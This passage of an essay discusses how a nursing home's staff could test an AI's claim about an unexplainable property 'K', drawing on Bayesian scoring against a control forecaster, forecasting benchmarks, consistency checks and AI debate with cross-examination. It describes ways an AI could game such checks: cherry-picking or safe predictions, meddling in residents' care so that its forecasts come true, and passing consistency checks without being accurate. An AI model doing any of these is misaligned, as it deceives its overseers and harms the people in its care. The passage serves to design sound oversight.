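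Tulodziecki replies that Farr's assumptions were already as weak as they could be while still yielding his predictions. He assumed that rotting matter gives off something that causes disease and that air carries it to people, and she argues that germ theory kept neither claim. She goes too far in saying that air does not transmit disease, since some germs are airborne. But cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water and food, so her objection still holds for Farr's law.

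One could weaken Farr's assumptions further, to "whatever causes cholera is more plentiful on low ground." This does not mention air, and it is enough to predict that deaths will fall with height, though not to predict Farr's exact curve. It may be true, if low-lying districts tended to have dirtier water. But it does little more than describe the pattern Farr had found. If his success supported only this assumption, it did not support the claim about bad air, which was the part of the theory people cared about.

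*Understanding the selective realist defence against the pmi* (2017) offers realists another defence. Vickers argues that an assumption can contribute to a prediction and still not deserve belief, and that realists need only show that the false assumptions are of this kind, without saying which of the others are true. This may be enough to defend realism against examples from history. It is less useful to someone deciding now whether to believe a new theory, because they don't yet know which of its assumptions will turn out to be false.

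A successful prediction can favour a theory even if false theories sometimes succeed too, but Bayes' rule explains why Farr's law was such poor evidence against Snow. To use invented figures, suppose the pattern had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if bad air caused cholera, and a 75 per cent chance if dirty water did, because low districts often had both bad air and dirty water. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 75, or 1.2, which would barely change anyone's mind. A better fit between Farr's curve and the data would not have helped much if the rival theory led people to expect nearly the same curve.

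### Tests that a rival theory would fail

Snow's comparison was a better test than Farr's because the two theories predicted different results for it. An eight-to-one gap between the customers of two water companies would have been very surprising if foul air caused cholera. Suppose the chance of such a gap was 2 per cent if foul air was the cause and 80 per cent if dirty water was. The likelihood ratio would then be 40 in favour of water.

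This standard also shows a limit of Pasteur's trial. Anyone who thought the vaccine was useless expected the vaccinated sheep to die, so their survival was strong evidence against that view, but weaker evidence against the zymotic theory. Zymotic theorists already explained why people catch some diseases only once by saying that the first attack uses up the fermentable material in the blood. They could have said that the vaccine did the same thing more gently. Pasteur's own idea about nutrients was similar. Koch's experiments with anthrax bacteria did more to show that a living microbe was responsible.

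Pasteur's trial was also better than Snow's study because Pasteur wrote down his prediction a week before the first injection, so he could not adjust it afterwards to suit the result. He had said beforehand that the four unvaccinated cattle might only fall ill. If he had predicted that they would die, he would have been wrong. Snow had published his theory five years before the 1854 comparison, but he and his opponents had not agreed beforehand on what the death counts would have to show.

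It also mattered that opponents could check the results themselves. Rossignol could see which sheep had died without accepting, or even understanding, germ theory. Snow's critics could count deaths too, but they had to take more on trust, including his statement that the two companies' customers were otherwise alike.

A good forecast about K would need the same strengths. The AI would have to make it before the residents changed routines, and the nurses who doubted K would have to be able to check it. The forecast should also probably fail if K were not the cause, so the staff would first have to rule out ordinary causes such as the blinds. This leaves open who should choose the forecasts, since an AI that picks its own can pick easy ones.

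### A cause and a value

The people in these disputes agreed on what they were trying to prevent, though they disagreed about much else. Farr and Snow both wanted fewer people to die of cholera. Rossignol doubted Pasteur's theory, but not that anthrax was bad for farmers and their animals. Once someone had shown what caused a disease, everyone already had a reason to act on it, so supporters of germ theory never had to argue that the disease was worth preventing.

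The history of germ theory is a good model for one version of the AI's moral claim. Before 1847, a Viennese medical student whose hands looked clean could not tell whether they carried what was killing the mothers, yet the difference mattered a great deal to what he ought to do because of its effects. If K harms the residents by disturbing their sleep, it could matter in the same way. The staff would need only the bridge premise that the disturbance is bad for the residents, which they probably already accept.

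The model does not help with the claim that K in itself wrongs the residents. The trial at Pouilly-le-Fort raised its own moral question, because Pasteur deliberately infected the unvaccinated animals, and 24 sheep and a goat died. The result gave people a good idea of how many animals the vaccine might save, but Rossignol could not have learned from the death count whether saving them justified killing the 25.

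## Who should choose the predictions, and how should they be scored?

Suppose the AI makes 20 predictions based on K and 18 of them come true. The staff can't tell from the score alone how strong this evidence is. The AI may have picked events that were likely anyway, or made 100 predictions and reported only the best 20. It also plans the residents' care, so it could have helped bring about the results.

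### A procedure for the nursing home

The blind test compared two routines, but a test of K's effects needs more. If K only ever came with one routine, anyone who knew the routine's name could predict a resident's night as well as someone who knew about K. So suppose the home already uses ten variants of the morning routine, and the AI watches recordings of them and says that five have K. A team of testers from outside the home then runs the test as follows:

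1. The AI writes down how it gets from K to its predictions. It cannot explain K, but it can say that K disturbs sleep within a week of a switch. It also lists its auxiliary assumptions, such as that the bedside sensors work, so that the testers can check them first.
2. The AI predicts how each resident would sleep on each variant, and gives every prediction a probability. For example, it might give a probability of 0.9 that Mrs Hill will wake more often if she moves to variant 6. The testers lock the list away so that nobody can change it.
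3. The testers, or a rival AI, choose 20 residents and pick two variants for each, one with K and one without. A coin toss decides which of the two the resident gets, and so which prediction counts.
4. People who do not know which variant a resident had read the sensor records and judge whether she woke more often.
5. The testers count all 20 results. If a sensor breaks, they follow a rule they wrote down before the test began.

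The carers know which variant they are using, but nobody tells them which variants have K or what the AI predicted. The AI doesn't find out how the coins landed until the test is over. Writing down the assumptions first makes it harder for the AI to explain away a failure by blaming a faulty assumption, as Pasteur did when he blamed the vets in Turin.

### A second forecaster that may not use K

The most important safeguard is a control, a second forecaster that has the same data as the AI (recordings, sleep records and medication charts) but may not use K. Before the test starts, it gives its own probability for every prediction on the list. Its forecasts estimate how likely each event was without relying on K.

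The philosopher Alan Musgrave proposed a similar standard for scientific theories in 1974. He counted a result as a novel prediction of a theory only if the best rival theory did not also predict it (*Prediction versus Accommodation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

Suppose the AI gives each of the 20 predictions a probability of 0.9, and the control gives each one 0.6. When a prediction comes true, the AI's probability was 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5 times the control's. When a prediction fails, the AI had put the chance of failure at 0.1 and the control had put it at 0.4, so the ratio is 0.25. If the results are independent, the ratios multiply. For 18 hits and 2 misses, the likelihood ratio is:

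1.5^18 × 0.25^2 ≈ 1,478 × 0.0625 ≈ 92

The results were about 92 times more probable on the AI's forecasts than on the control's. Someone who had put the odds that K affects sleep at 1 to 99, and who accepted the two sets of forecasts as the right probabilities with and without K, would now put the odds at about 92 to 99, a probability of 48 per cent. But if the control had also given every prediction 0.9, each ratio would have been 1, and so would their product. The results would then have been no evidence that K affects sleep, even though 18 predictions came true.

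Under this scoring, one miss cancels out more than three hits. With 17 hits the ratio would be about 15, and with 16 it would be about 2.6. With 15 it would be 0.43, which favours the control even though the AI was right three times out of four. The scoring therefore discourages exaggerated confidence, since the same 15 hits would have produced a ratio of 2.7 in the AI's favour if it had given each prediction a probability of 0.75.

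Forecasting tournaments use almost the same calculation. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares two forecasters by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and multiplying it by 100. On that scale, the AI's lead over the control would average 22.6 points a prediction. Professional human forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025.

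The figure of 92 is too high if the results are not independent. For example, a noisy boiler could wake all 20 residents if they slept on one corridor. If, at the extreme, all the predictions had to succeed or fail together, 20 hits would be no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio would be 1.5 instead of 3,325. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason. To reduce this risk, the testers could choose residents from different wards and spread the switches over several months.

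A fair control is hard to find. If the testers use a weaker AI, it may lose just because it is worse at forecasting. If they use a copy of the AI being tested, the copy may use K without mentioning it, and the ratio could then be near 1 even if K is real. A better design is to run one forecasting system twice on the same questions, giving it the tested AI's list of which variants have K in only one of the runs.

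ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, includes an experiment like this. Its organisers ran their own baseline models twice on identical questions, once with the price from a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, and once without it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of the public data, calculates that the models scored better with the price in 29 of 30 comparisons. The median gain was 15.66 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers "50 per cent" scores 50. Since the models and questions were the same, the price is the obvious explanation for the gain.

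A gain from the list of K-variants would be harder to interpret, because the testers would have to look for ordinary differences between the variants, as they did in the blind test.

### How well can AI systems forecast without K?

The better an AI is at forecasting in general, the less its hits support any one explanation it gives for them. Suppose a control without K could assign each prediction a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.6. The same 18 hits and 2 misses would still be an excellent record, but they would produce a ratio of about 1.04, which is almost no evidence for K.

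By 2026 the best AI systems had become very good forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The top system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also too close to the superforecasters for the test to tell them apart. But the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, and it acknowledged that its statistical method for comparing them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable with time.

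In a more direct comparison, Metaculus gave the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems between January and April 2026. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points a question, down from 20 points a year earlier, and the difference was small enough that it could have been due to luck. But individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system. In September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

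In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the claim of parity because the superforecasters in the 2024 comparison worked largely alone, though they usually do better in teams. It also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, where 1 would be a perfect match.

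Dominus's analysis gives some support to this suspicion. A forecaster who submitted the market price from each question would score 70.93. The organisers' baseline models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did clearly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus had allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so copying would not explain why the best AI systems matched their performance.

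These results may also not apply to the kind of forecast the nursing home needs. Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but the AI must predict how Mrs Hill will sleep *if* she moves to variant 6. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts the author consulted thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average clever person.

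Forecasting what a change will cause is harder still. People who move to a new routine may already be sleeping badly, so a forecaster could correctly predict their broken nights without knowing what the routine does. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens. The home can't replay Mrs Hill's week, but if it tosses a coin to choose her routine, bad sleepers are no more likely to end up on one variant than the other.

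A good record on elections and share prices therefore doesn't reliably show how well an AI could predict the residents' sleep without K. The testers need to measure how well the control does this task, perhaps with practice questions about earlier changes of routine. If the control does it badly, even a useless K might appear to help.

### Does the prediction have to come first?

The AI could offer the staff some evidence without waiting for new results, by going through five years of sleep records and showing that K fits them. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts *accommodation*, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it supports a theory less than prediction does.

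John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes agreed that it makes no difference whether a theory is proposed before or after the data are seen. He explained that theories proposed beforehand seem more credible because the people who propose them usually have some other reason to believe them, and that reason strengthens the theory.

Many philosophers now accept a compromise that Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls weak predictivism. On this view, the fact that a theory predicted its data has no special value in itself, but it is a sign of something else that does. Philosophers disagree mainly about what that something is.

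Peter Lipton answered that prediction rules out fudging, because a person who doesn't yet know the facts can't bend a theory to fit them. Someone who already knows the facts can do this without noticing how unnatural the theory has become. For example, chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When they learned that some things gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight.

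Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, worry about a more specific fault, overfitting. Measurements always include some random error, so a curve that passes through every point on a graph has usually been fitted partly to the errors and will do badly on new points. They argue that accommodation is a bad method only if it fails to guard against this. When people can compare how simple two theories are and how well they fit the data, it doesn't matter which one predicted the data, but it can matter a lot when people don't know what the theories are or how anyone arrived at them.

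Roger White compared the theorist to an archer, with the reliability of her methods as her aim. A theory's fit with the data is evidence that her methods are good at finding the truth only if she did not design the theory to fit. White thinks that whether she did would matter even to someone who knew all the evidence, because nobody can be completely sure how reliable those methods are.

These arguments favour prediction more strongly for K than for most scientific theories. Chemists could see for themselves that negative weight was a strange idea, but the staff can't understand K. They can't tell whether the AI has adjusted it to fit the old records, or whether it is simple or has many exceptions, so they have to rely on outward signs such as successful predictions.

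Even so, White's archer shows a limit on what the staff would learn, and an example from Patrick Maher makes it clearer. If someone correctly calls 99 coin tosses in advance, we should believe her about the hundredth, because she evidently has a reliable method. But we still wouldn't know what the method was. If she said she could hear the coins thinking, her record would hardly be a reason to believe that coins think. In the same way, a record of correct predictions would give the staff reason to trust the AI's next one, but little reason to believe its account of K.

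### Choosing tests that could expose a mistake

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks the emphasis should be on whether a test is *severe*, not on timing. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. A claim can pass a severe test even with the data used to construct it. For example, a teacher who averages her students' exam scores bases her claim about the average entirely on those scores, but the claim could hardly have fitted them if it were false.

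The AI can most easily avoid a severe test by making safe predictions. Suppose it gives "Mrs Hill will wake at least once this month" a probability of 0.99 and the control gives it 0.98. If the prediction comes true, the ratio of the two probabilities is only 1.01. A bolder prediction to which the AI gives 0.7 and the control 0.2 produces a ratio of 3.5 if it comes true, even though the AI is less sure of it.

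The testers should therefore choose predictions on which the AI and the control strongly disagree. They can do this without understanding K, by comparing two columns of numbers. They can also add questions, about appetite or restlessness for example, and require the AI to answer them. Including a random sample of the remaining predictions would make it harder for the AI to guess which ones mattered. Metaculus used random sampling, within some scheduling limits, to decide which of the questions the AI systems answered would also go to its professional forecasters.

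A rival AI could search for predictions that K's supporters would find embarrassing. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can already write their own questions about the future, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The testers would have to reward the rival for finding predictions that fail. They should also prefer a rival from another developer, since two systems with similar training may overlook the same weaknesses.

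A second way to avoid a severe test is to report only the successes. Mayo's example is a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely by chance, and a researcher who reported only those would have misled readers. *Ethno-racial categorisations for biomedical studies* describes an imaginary drug trial with the same fault. The drug appears useless, so the scientist divides the patients by sex, then by race, and then by both, until she finds a group that seems to have benefited.

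An AI could do this on a much larger scale. If it proposed 100 imaginary distinctions and each had a 1 per cent chance of passing its test by luck, at least one would pass about 63 per cent of the time. Staff who heard only about that one would think the evidence was strong. To prevent this, the testers need a record of every distinction the AI proposed and every prediction it made about K. They also need a rule for unanswered questions. ForecastBench, for example, fills in a missing forecast as 50 per cent and leaves systems that miss more than 5 per cent of the questions off its leaderboard.

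It also helps if somebody else names the claim to be tested before looking at the results. Dominus set aside the 437 forecasters who had done significantly worse than the market price before correcting for the number of tests. Luck alone would make about two of the other 90 look significantly better than the price, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Other people had already singled out both, so Dominus argues that their results deserve more attention than those of two names picked from a list of 527.

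### Predictions that cause their own success

Telling someone a prediction can change whether it comes true. If a night nurse hears that Mrs Hill will sleep badly, he may look in on her more often and wake her, making the prediction come true. Or he may give her a warm drink and an extra blanket that help her sleep, making a sound prediction fail.

The control doesn't protect against this, because it doesn't take the nurse's visits into account. It would still give the prediction 0.6, and K would get the credit for what the nurse had done. The testers therefore have to keep the predictions secret, except for those about dangerous events such as falls. In those cases they would have to warn the staff and leave the prediction out of the score, under a rule set beforehand.

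Secrecy does not stop the AI itself from interfering. An AI that plans the residents' care could move the medication round or change the heating, and it might do so if its training had rewarded accurate forecasts. The coin tosses make this harder, because the AI doesn't know which residents it would need to disturb. If it disturbed all of them, the predictions about K-variants would come true and the others would fail. With ten residents on each kind of variant, the final ratio would be about 18,000 to 1 in the control's favour. But the AI could cheat successfully if it found out how the coins had landed, so during the test the home should cut off its access to the daily notes and have someone else plan the care.

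Dellsén points out that accommodation has an advantage here. People who make a prediction may be tempted to manipulate or invent data to confirm it, but they could hardly have done so with data that existed before anyone had thought of the theory. Dellsén is writing about dishonest scientists, but the point applies equally to an AI that can influence what it predicts. If the AI first made a claim about K this spring, nobody can have disturbed Mrs Hill's sleep last winter to support it.

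The home could get some of the benefits of both methods by giving the AI half of its old sleep records and asking it to predict the other half. The AI could not have fitted K to records it had never seen, or changed the nights they describe. But it is hard to make sure that the AI hasn't seen them. *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims that AI systems have beaten superforecasters on questions whose answers were already known, partly because the answers can leak into the information the systems receive. The testers would also still need to try K on new cases, because nobody assigned the routines at random in the old ones.

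## What can cross-examination for consistency establish?

A blind test or a forecast needs an event that people can observe, such as a resident waking at night. Some of the AI's statements about K, such as that K in itself wrongs the residents, imply no such event. The staff can still ask the AI more questions and check whether its answers could all be true together.

Lawyers check witnesses' statements for consistency. Suppose a man says he spent all of Tuesday evening at home, and later says he met his brother in a café at eight that evening. A juror can know that at least one of the statements is false without having been in either place, but can't know which one from the contradiction alone. If the man had stuck to one story, it could still have been false.

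### At least one answer is wrong

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a test for AI systems whose answers nobody can mark. The tester looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a particular way, whatever those answers are. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should have given it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive the group stage to win. If the second figure was lower, at least one forecast was wrong, and the tester could see this without knowing anything about the team.

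One test of the method used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. People can rarely tell whether a rating is right, but the rules of chess imply that some ratings must match. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, its rating must stay the same when the board is turned around. Turning the board can change the game only when there are pawns, which move in one direction, or when a side can still castle, which depends on where the king and rook started.

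The researchers rotated and reflected 200,000 positions of this kind. Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of them, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09 per cent. A few of its mistakes were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move that gave White an opportunity for checkmate. Once Black had made that move, Leela put Black's chance at zero.

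When the researchers used a program that kept altering positions to make Leela contradict itself, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions. A cross-examiner who looks for contradictions is therefore a better tester than one who asks whatever comes to mind. But Leela was an excellent player despite its contradictions, so catching the nursing home's AI in one would prove only that some of what it says about K is false, not that K is imaginary.

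The language models of 2023 contradicted themselves far more often. GPT-4 forecast that some sporting records would get worse over time, which a record can't do. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, sometimes granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to his criminal record. The bail check differs from the others because logic alone doesn't rule out an extra crime helping a defendant. The researchers had to make the moral assumption that it shouldn't. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but a check on K might need one that people do dispute.

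### Betting against a forecaster

A bet can measure how much a forecaster's probabilities conflict. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that a candidate will win an election and 0.7 that she won't. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if she wins and 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if she doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the forecaster spends 1.2, gets back 1, and loses 0.2 whatever the result. The trader who sold the tickets makes a certain profit, which economists call *arbitrage*.

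Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, refined this measure. In simple betting, the pair 0.5 and 0.6 is as bad as the pair 0.89 and 0.01, since each misses a total of 1 by 0.1. But the second pair is more jarring, because the forecaster has put the chance of the same event at both 11 per cent and 1 per cent. They therefore imagined a market whose payments depend on the logarithms of the probabilities. If the forecaster gives an event the probability *p* and its negation the probability *q*, the trader's guaranteed profit is:

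−2 × ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check, about 0.04 for 0.5 and 0.7, and about 0.06 for 0.89 and 0.01.

The researchers applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight language models of the time. They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and what happened. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency and error rose together perfectly. These are some of the results for the arbitrage measure:

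| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chances of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question leaves the probability unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

So consistency was a useful sign of accuracy overall, but some checks were nearly useless on one set of questions. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because stronger models tend to do better on all tasks. A model's error rate on a general exam correlated with its forecasting errors at 0.55 on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second, not far below the figures for the ten checks.

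Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the trader's profit. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other checks or more accurate. They point out that a forecaster that answered "50 per cent" to everything would pass several of the checks perfectly.

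An AI that has learned to pass consistency checks may therefore have learned nothing else. Christiano and colleagues raised a similar worry about dishonest AI systems in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. The nursing home's staff would do better to keep some of their checks secret and use an AI whose developer had not trained it on them.

### Questions the staff could ask about K

The staff could cross-examine the AI in at least four ways without understanding K:

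1. The same facts should get the same verdict. The staff show the AI a recording and ask whether the routine has K, then put the same question to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the first answer.
2. Rewording should change nothing. If the AI says that a routine wrongs Mrs Hill, it shouldn't also agree that the routine does her no wrong.
3. Rankings should not run in circles. If variant 1 is worse than variant 2, and variant 2 is worse than variant 3, then variant 3 should not be worse than variant 1.
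4. The AI's stated reasons should predict its new verdicts. It can't explain K, but it might say that K depends only on what happens before breakfast. The staff can then change the breakfast and see whether the verdict changes.

The last check is the most demanding, because the AI's reasons have to hold for cases it hasn't seen. Hewitt and colleagues tested a model's explanations of its invented words in much the same way.

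Rewording the question is safer than rewriting the case. The rules of chess guarantee that a rotated board is equivalent to the original, but a rewritten care record may no longer describe a routine with K. The same difficulty arises in *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), which retold moral scenarios from the standpoints of duty, consequences and character while keeping the underlying situation the same, and found that language models' answers were not reliably consistent across the versions. Readers can judge whether two versions of an ordinary dilemma are morally equivalent, but with K the staff would have to ask the AI beforehand which changes leave K intact, as they did with the disguises in the blind test.

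Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers by chance. To separate chance from the effect of wording, the staff have to ask each version many times. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) did this with nine models and three invented situations. In one, an AI that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals escape. Each situation had five wordings and five levels of seriousness, and every model was given each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

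The researchers regarded both choices as defensible and measured only how consistently the models chose between them. In the worst case, rewording a situation without changing any morally relevant fact changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points, the difference between almost never and almost always. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one situation.

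The models did better when the stakes changed. As the harm grew, a model could reasonably switch from one choice to the other, but it should not have switched back. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and situation showed clear reversals. In one situation, a confused elderly customer had already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price, which was half the customer's monthly pension.

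The researchers acknowledge that three situations are too few to rank the models. But if rewording can reverse a model's verdict on a chemical leak, a single answer about whether a routine wrongs Mrs Hill has little value.

### Why question the copies separately?

Detectives question suspects in separate rooms so that none of them can hear the others' answers and adjust his own to fit. Interactive proofs can use the same method. The graph test needed only one prover, but a verifier that questions two provers separately can check claims it couldn't check with one.

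A prover claims that she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, and a verifier wants to check this without reading the whole map. If he questions her alone about one border at a time, she can name two different colours for each border and make her later answers fit her earlier ones, even if her claim is false. He may have to ask about much of the map before she has to contradict an earlier answer or give two neighbouring regions the same colour.

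With two isolated provers, he can pick a border at random, ask the first prover for the colours on both sides, and ask the second for the colour on one side. He rejects the claim if the first prover gives both sides the same colour or if the provers disagree.

Suppose the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists. Even if the provers agreed on a plan beforehand, any list of colours the second one uses must give the same colour to both sides of at least one border. The verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking that border. If he does, the first prover must either admit that the colours match or contradict the second prover about one of the regions, and there is an even chance that the verifier asked the second prover about that region. Each round therefore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the lie, and the provers have at most a 0.7 per cent chance of getting through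 1,000 rounds without being caught.

On a map with trillions of borders, random questions would almost never hit the one bad border. In 1991 the computer scientists László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund published a way around this. They turned such claims into equations in which one flaw affects the answers to a large share of the possible questions. They proved that a verifier with limited time can, by questioning two isolated provers, check claims whose proofs are exponentially long, far too long for him to read. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that a single prover cannot convince him of all of these claims.

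The theorem holds even if the provers planned their answers together, which is encouraging for anyone questioning copies of the same AI. But it works because the claim about the map is a claim about consistency. In a valid colouring, the colours never clash, so provers who couldn't be caught in a clash would have proved that the map has a valid colouring. Copies of the AI, however, could give matching answers about K without proving that K wrongs anyone.

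### How cross-examination entered AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems should argue in front of a human who could not answer the question alone. The systems take turns making short statements, and the human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The human need not follow the whole argument, because the systems can narrow it down to a small point. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a dispute about a large computer program narrows to one function, then to which version of a software library the program uses, and a person can look that up.

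In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried this with human debaters and physics questions, and found that dishonest debaters could avoid being caught by changing what their words meant. For example, a debater might say that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), by arguing that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each statement is true on some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice. Whichever statement his opponent attacks, he can choose the reading that makes it true.

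The team's remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which statement is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient reading. If it says that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the opponent attacks one half of the argument, and if it says 5 is excluded, she attacks the other. If different copies give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't copy themselves, so the team approximated this with pairs of people. In theory, cross-examination increases the power of debate as much as a second prover increases the power of a verifier.

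Cross-examination does not help when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Suppose a quick test shows that a very large number has factors, but nobody can find them. A dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a value in the middle, and argues that there are no factors below it and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater isn't changing what his words mean, so cross-examination doesn't expose him. The OpenAI team found that people could construct similar arguments about physics, and that a judge could not easily distinguish them from honest arguments that also had many difficult steps.

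Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose new rules in reply. One AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the example about factors, an honest estimator could say that either half might be false. A prover that doesn't know where the factors are can't reliably show that this estimate is mistaken, so its argument fails.

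They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with roughly as much computation as the prover uses, but some sound arguments also fail as a result. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps all being true, small doubts about each step can leave the conclusion very uncertain. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it has an argument that tolerates small changes in the probabilities assigned to its steps. These are mathematical results about idealised debaters. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft.

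All these forms of debate end with a point the human can judge, but an argument about K may never reach one. If the AI says that a routine harms Mrs Hill because she wakes at night, the debate can end with the human checking the sensor records. If it says that K wrongs her in itself, the debaters may keep breaking the claim into parts until they reach "this gesture has K", which the human can assess no better than the original claim.

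### Can language models defend their moral verdicts?

Researchers usually test debate on questions with known answers. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, wanted a test for moral questions on which people disagree. They looked at how well a model could answer objections, regardless of whether its verdict was right.

They gave the same nine models 200 difficult dilemmas. For each verdict, they saved the reasoning the model produced before deciding and the justification it gave afterwards. Another model then identified the type of argument each text used, from a list drawn up by philosophers of argument. Each type has its own critical questions. For an argument from consequences, for instance, one question is how likely the consequences are. The original model had to answer these questions, and two AI judges scored its defence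 on whether its statements were believable and relevant, and whether together they gave enough reason for the conclusion.

Two judges scored each of the study's 3,389 defences, giving 6,778 scorings. In 18.2 per cent of the scorings, the defence got the lowest mark on at least one criterion. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of these failures. The judges found that a model had contradicted itself or abandoned its argument in only 144 scorings, or 2.1 per cent. When a defence was weak, the model had more often hedged with words such as "might" and "perhaps".

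If the nursing home's AI weakened its claim about K when challenged, the scoring could not show whether it was being honestly cautious or evasive. A careful adviser should weaken a claim when someone raises a good objection. But if the AI did so every time the staff challenged it, they would soon have no definite claim left to test.

Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine models tested. Claude does not seem to have favoured itself, since its defences failed 54.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 judged them about as harshly as Claude did. GPT-5.4's defences failed only 1 per cent of the time, and Claude agreed with nearly all of GPT-5.4's verdicts on them. The judges agreed about whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, but they would have agreed in about 70 per cent if each had failed 18.2 per cent of the defences at random. People settled the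 352 disagreements, but they would have missed any mistake that both judges made.

The results bear on a worry that Henselmans and colleagues take from a 2026 *Nature* article by Haas and others, who call it the facsimile problem. A model may produce text that looks like moral reasoning without doing anything like moral reasoning, just as an actor can play a surgeon without knowing medicine. Haas and her co-authors recommend tests designed to expose the imitation.

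Henselmans and colleagues argue that a mere imitation of moral reasoning should have failed when somebody questioned its individual steps, and that these models mostly didn't fail. This rules out a crude imitation, but a good one would also include answers to objections. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people defend their opinions, so a model could probably answer familiar objections whether or not it was reasoning morally.

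Together, the two studies, both from the same Amsterdam group, give a better reason for doubt. The nine models that defended their verdicts fairly well in one study changed their verdicts in the other when Libert and colleagues reworded the situation. The tasks differed, so neither study invalidates the other, but a model that can defend its verdicts evidently won't always keep them when the wording changes. Libert and colleagues see two possible explanations. A model may have a settled view that the wording partly hides, in which case better questioning could recover it. Or it may have no view apart from its response to each wording, in which case there would be no underlying view of K for the staff to find.

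### Consistent but wrong

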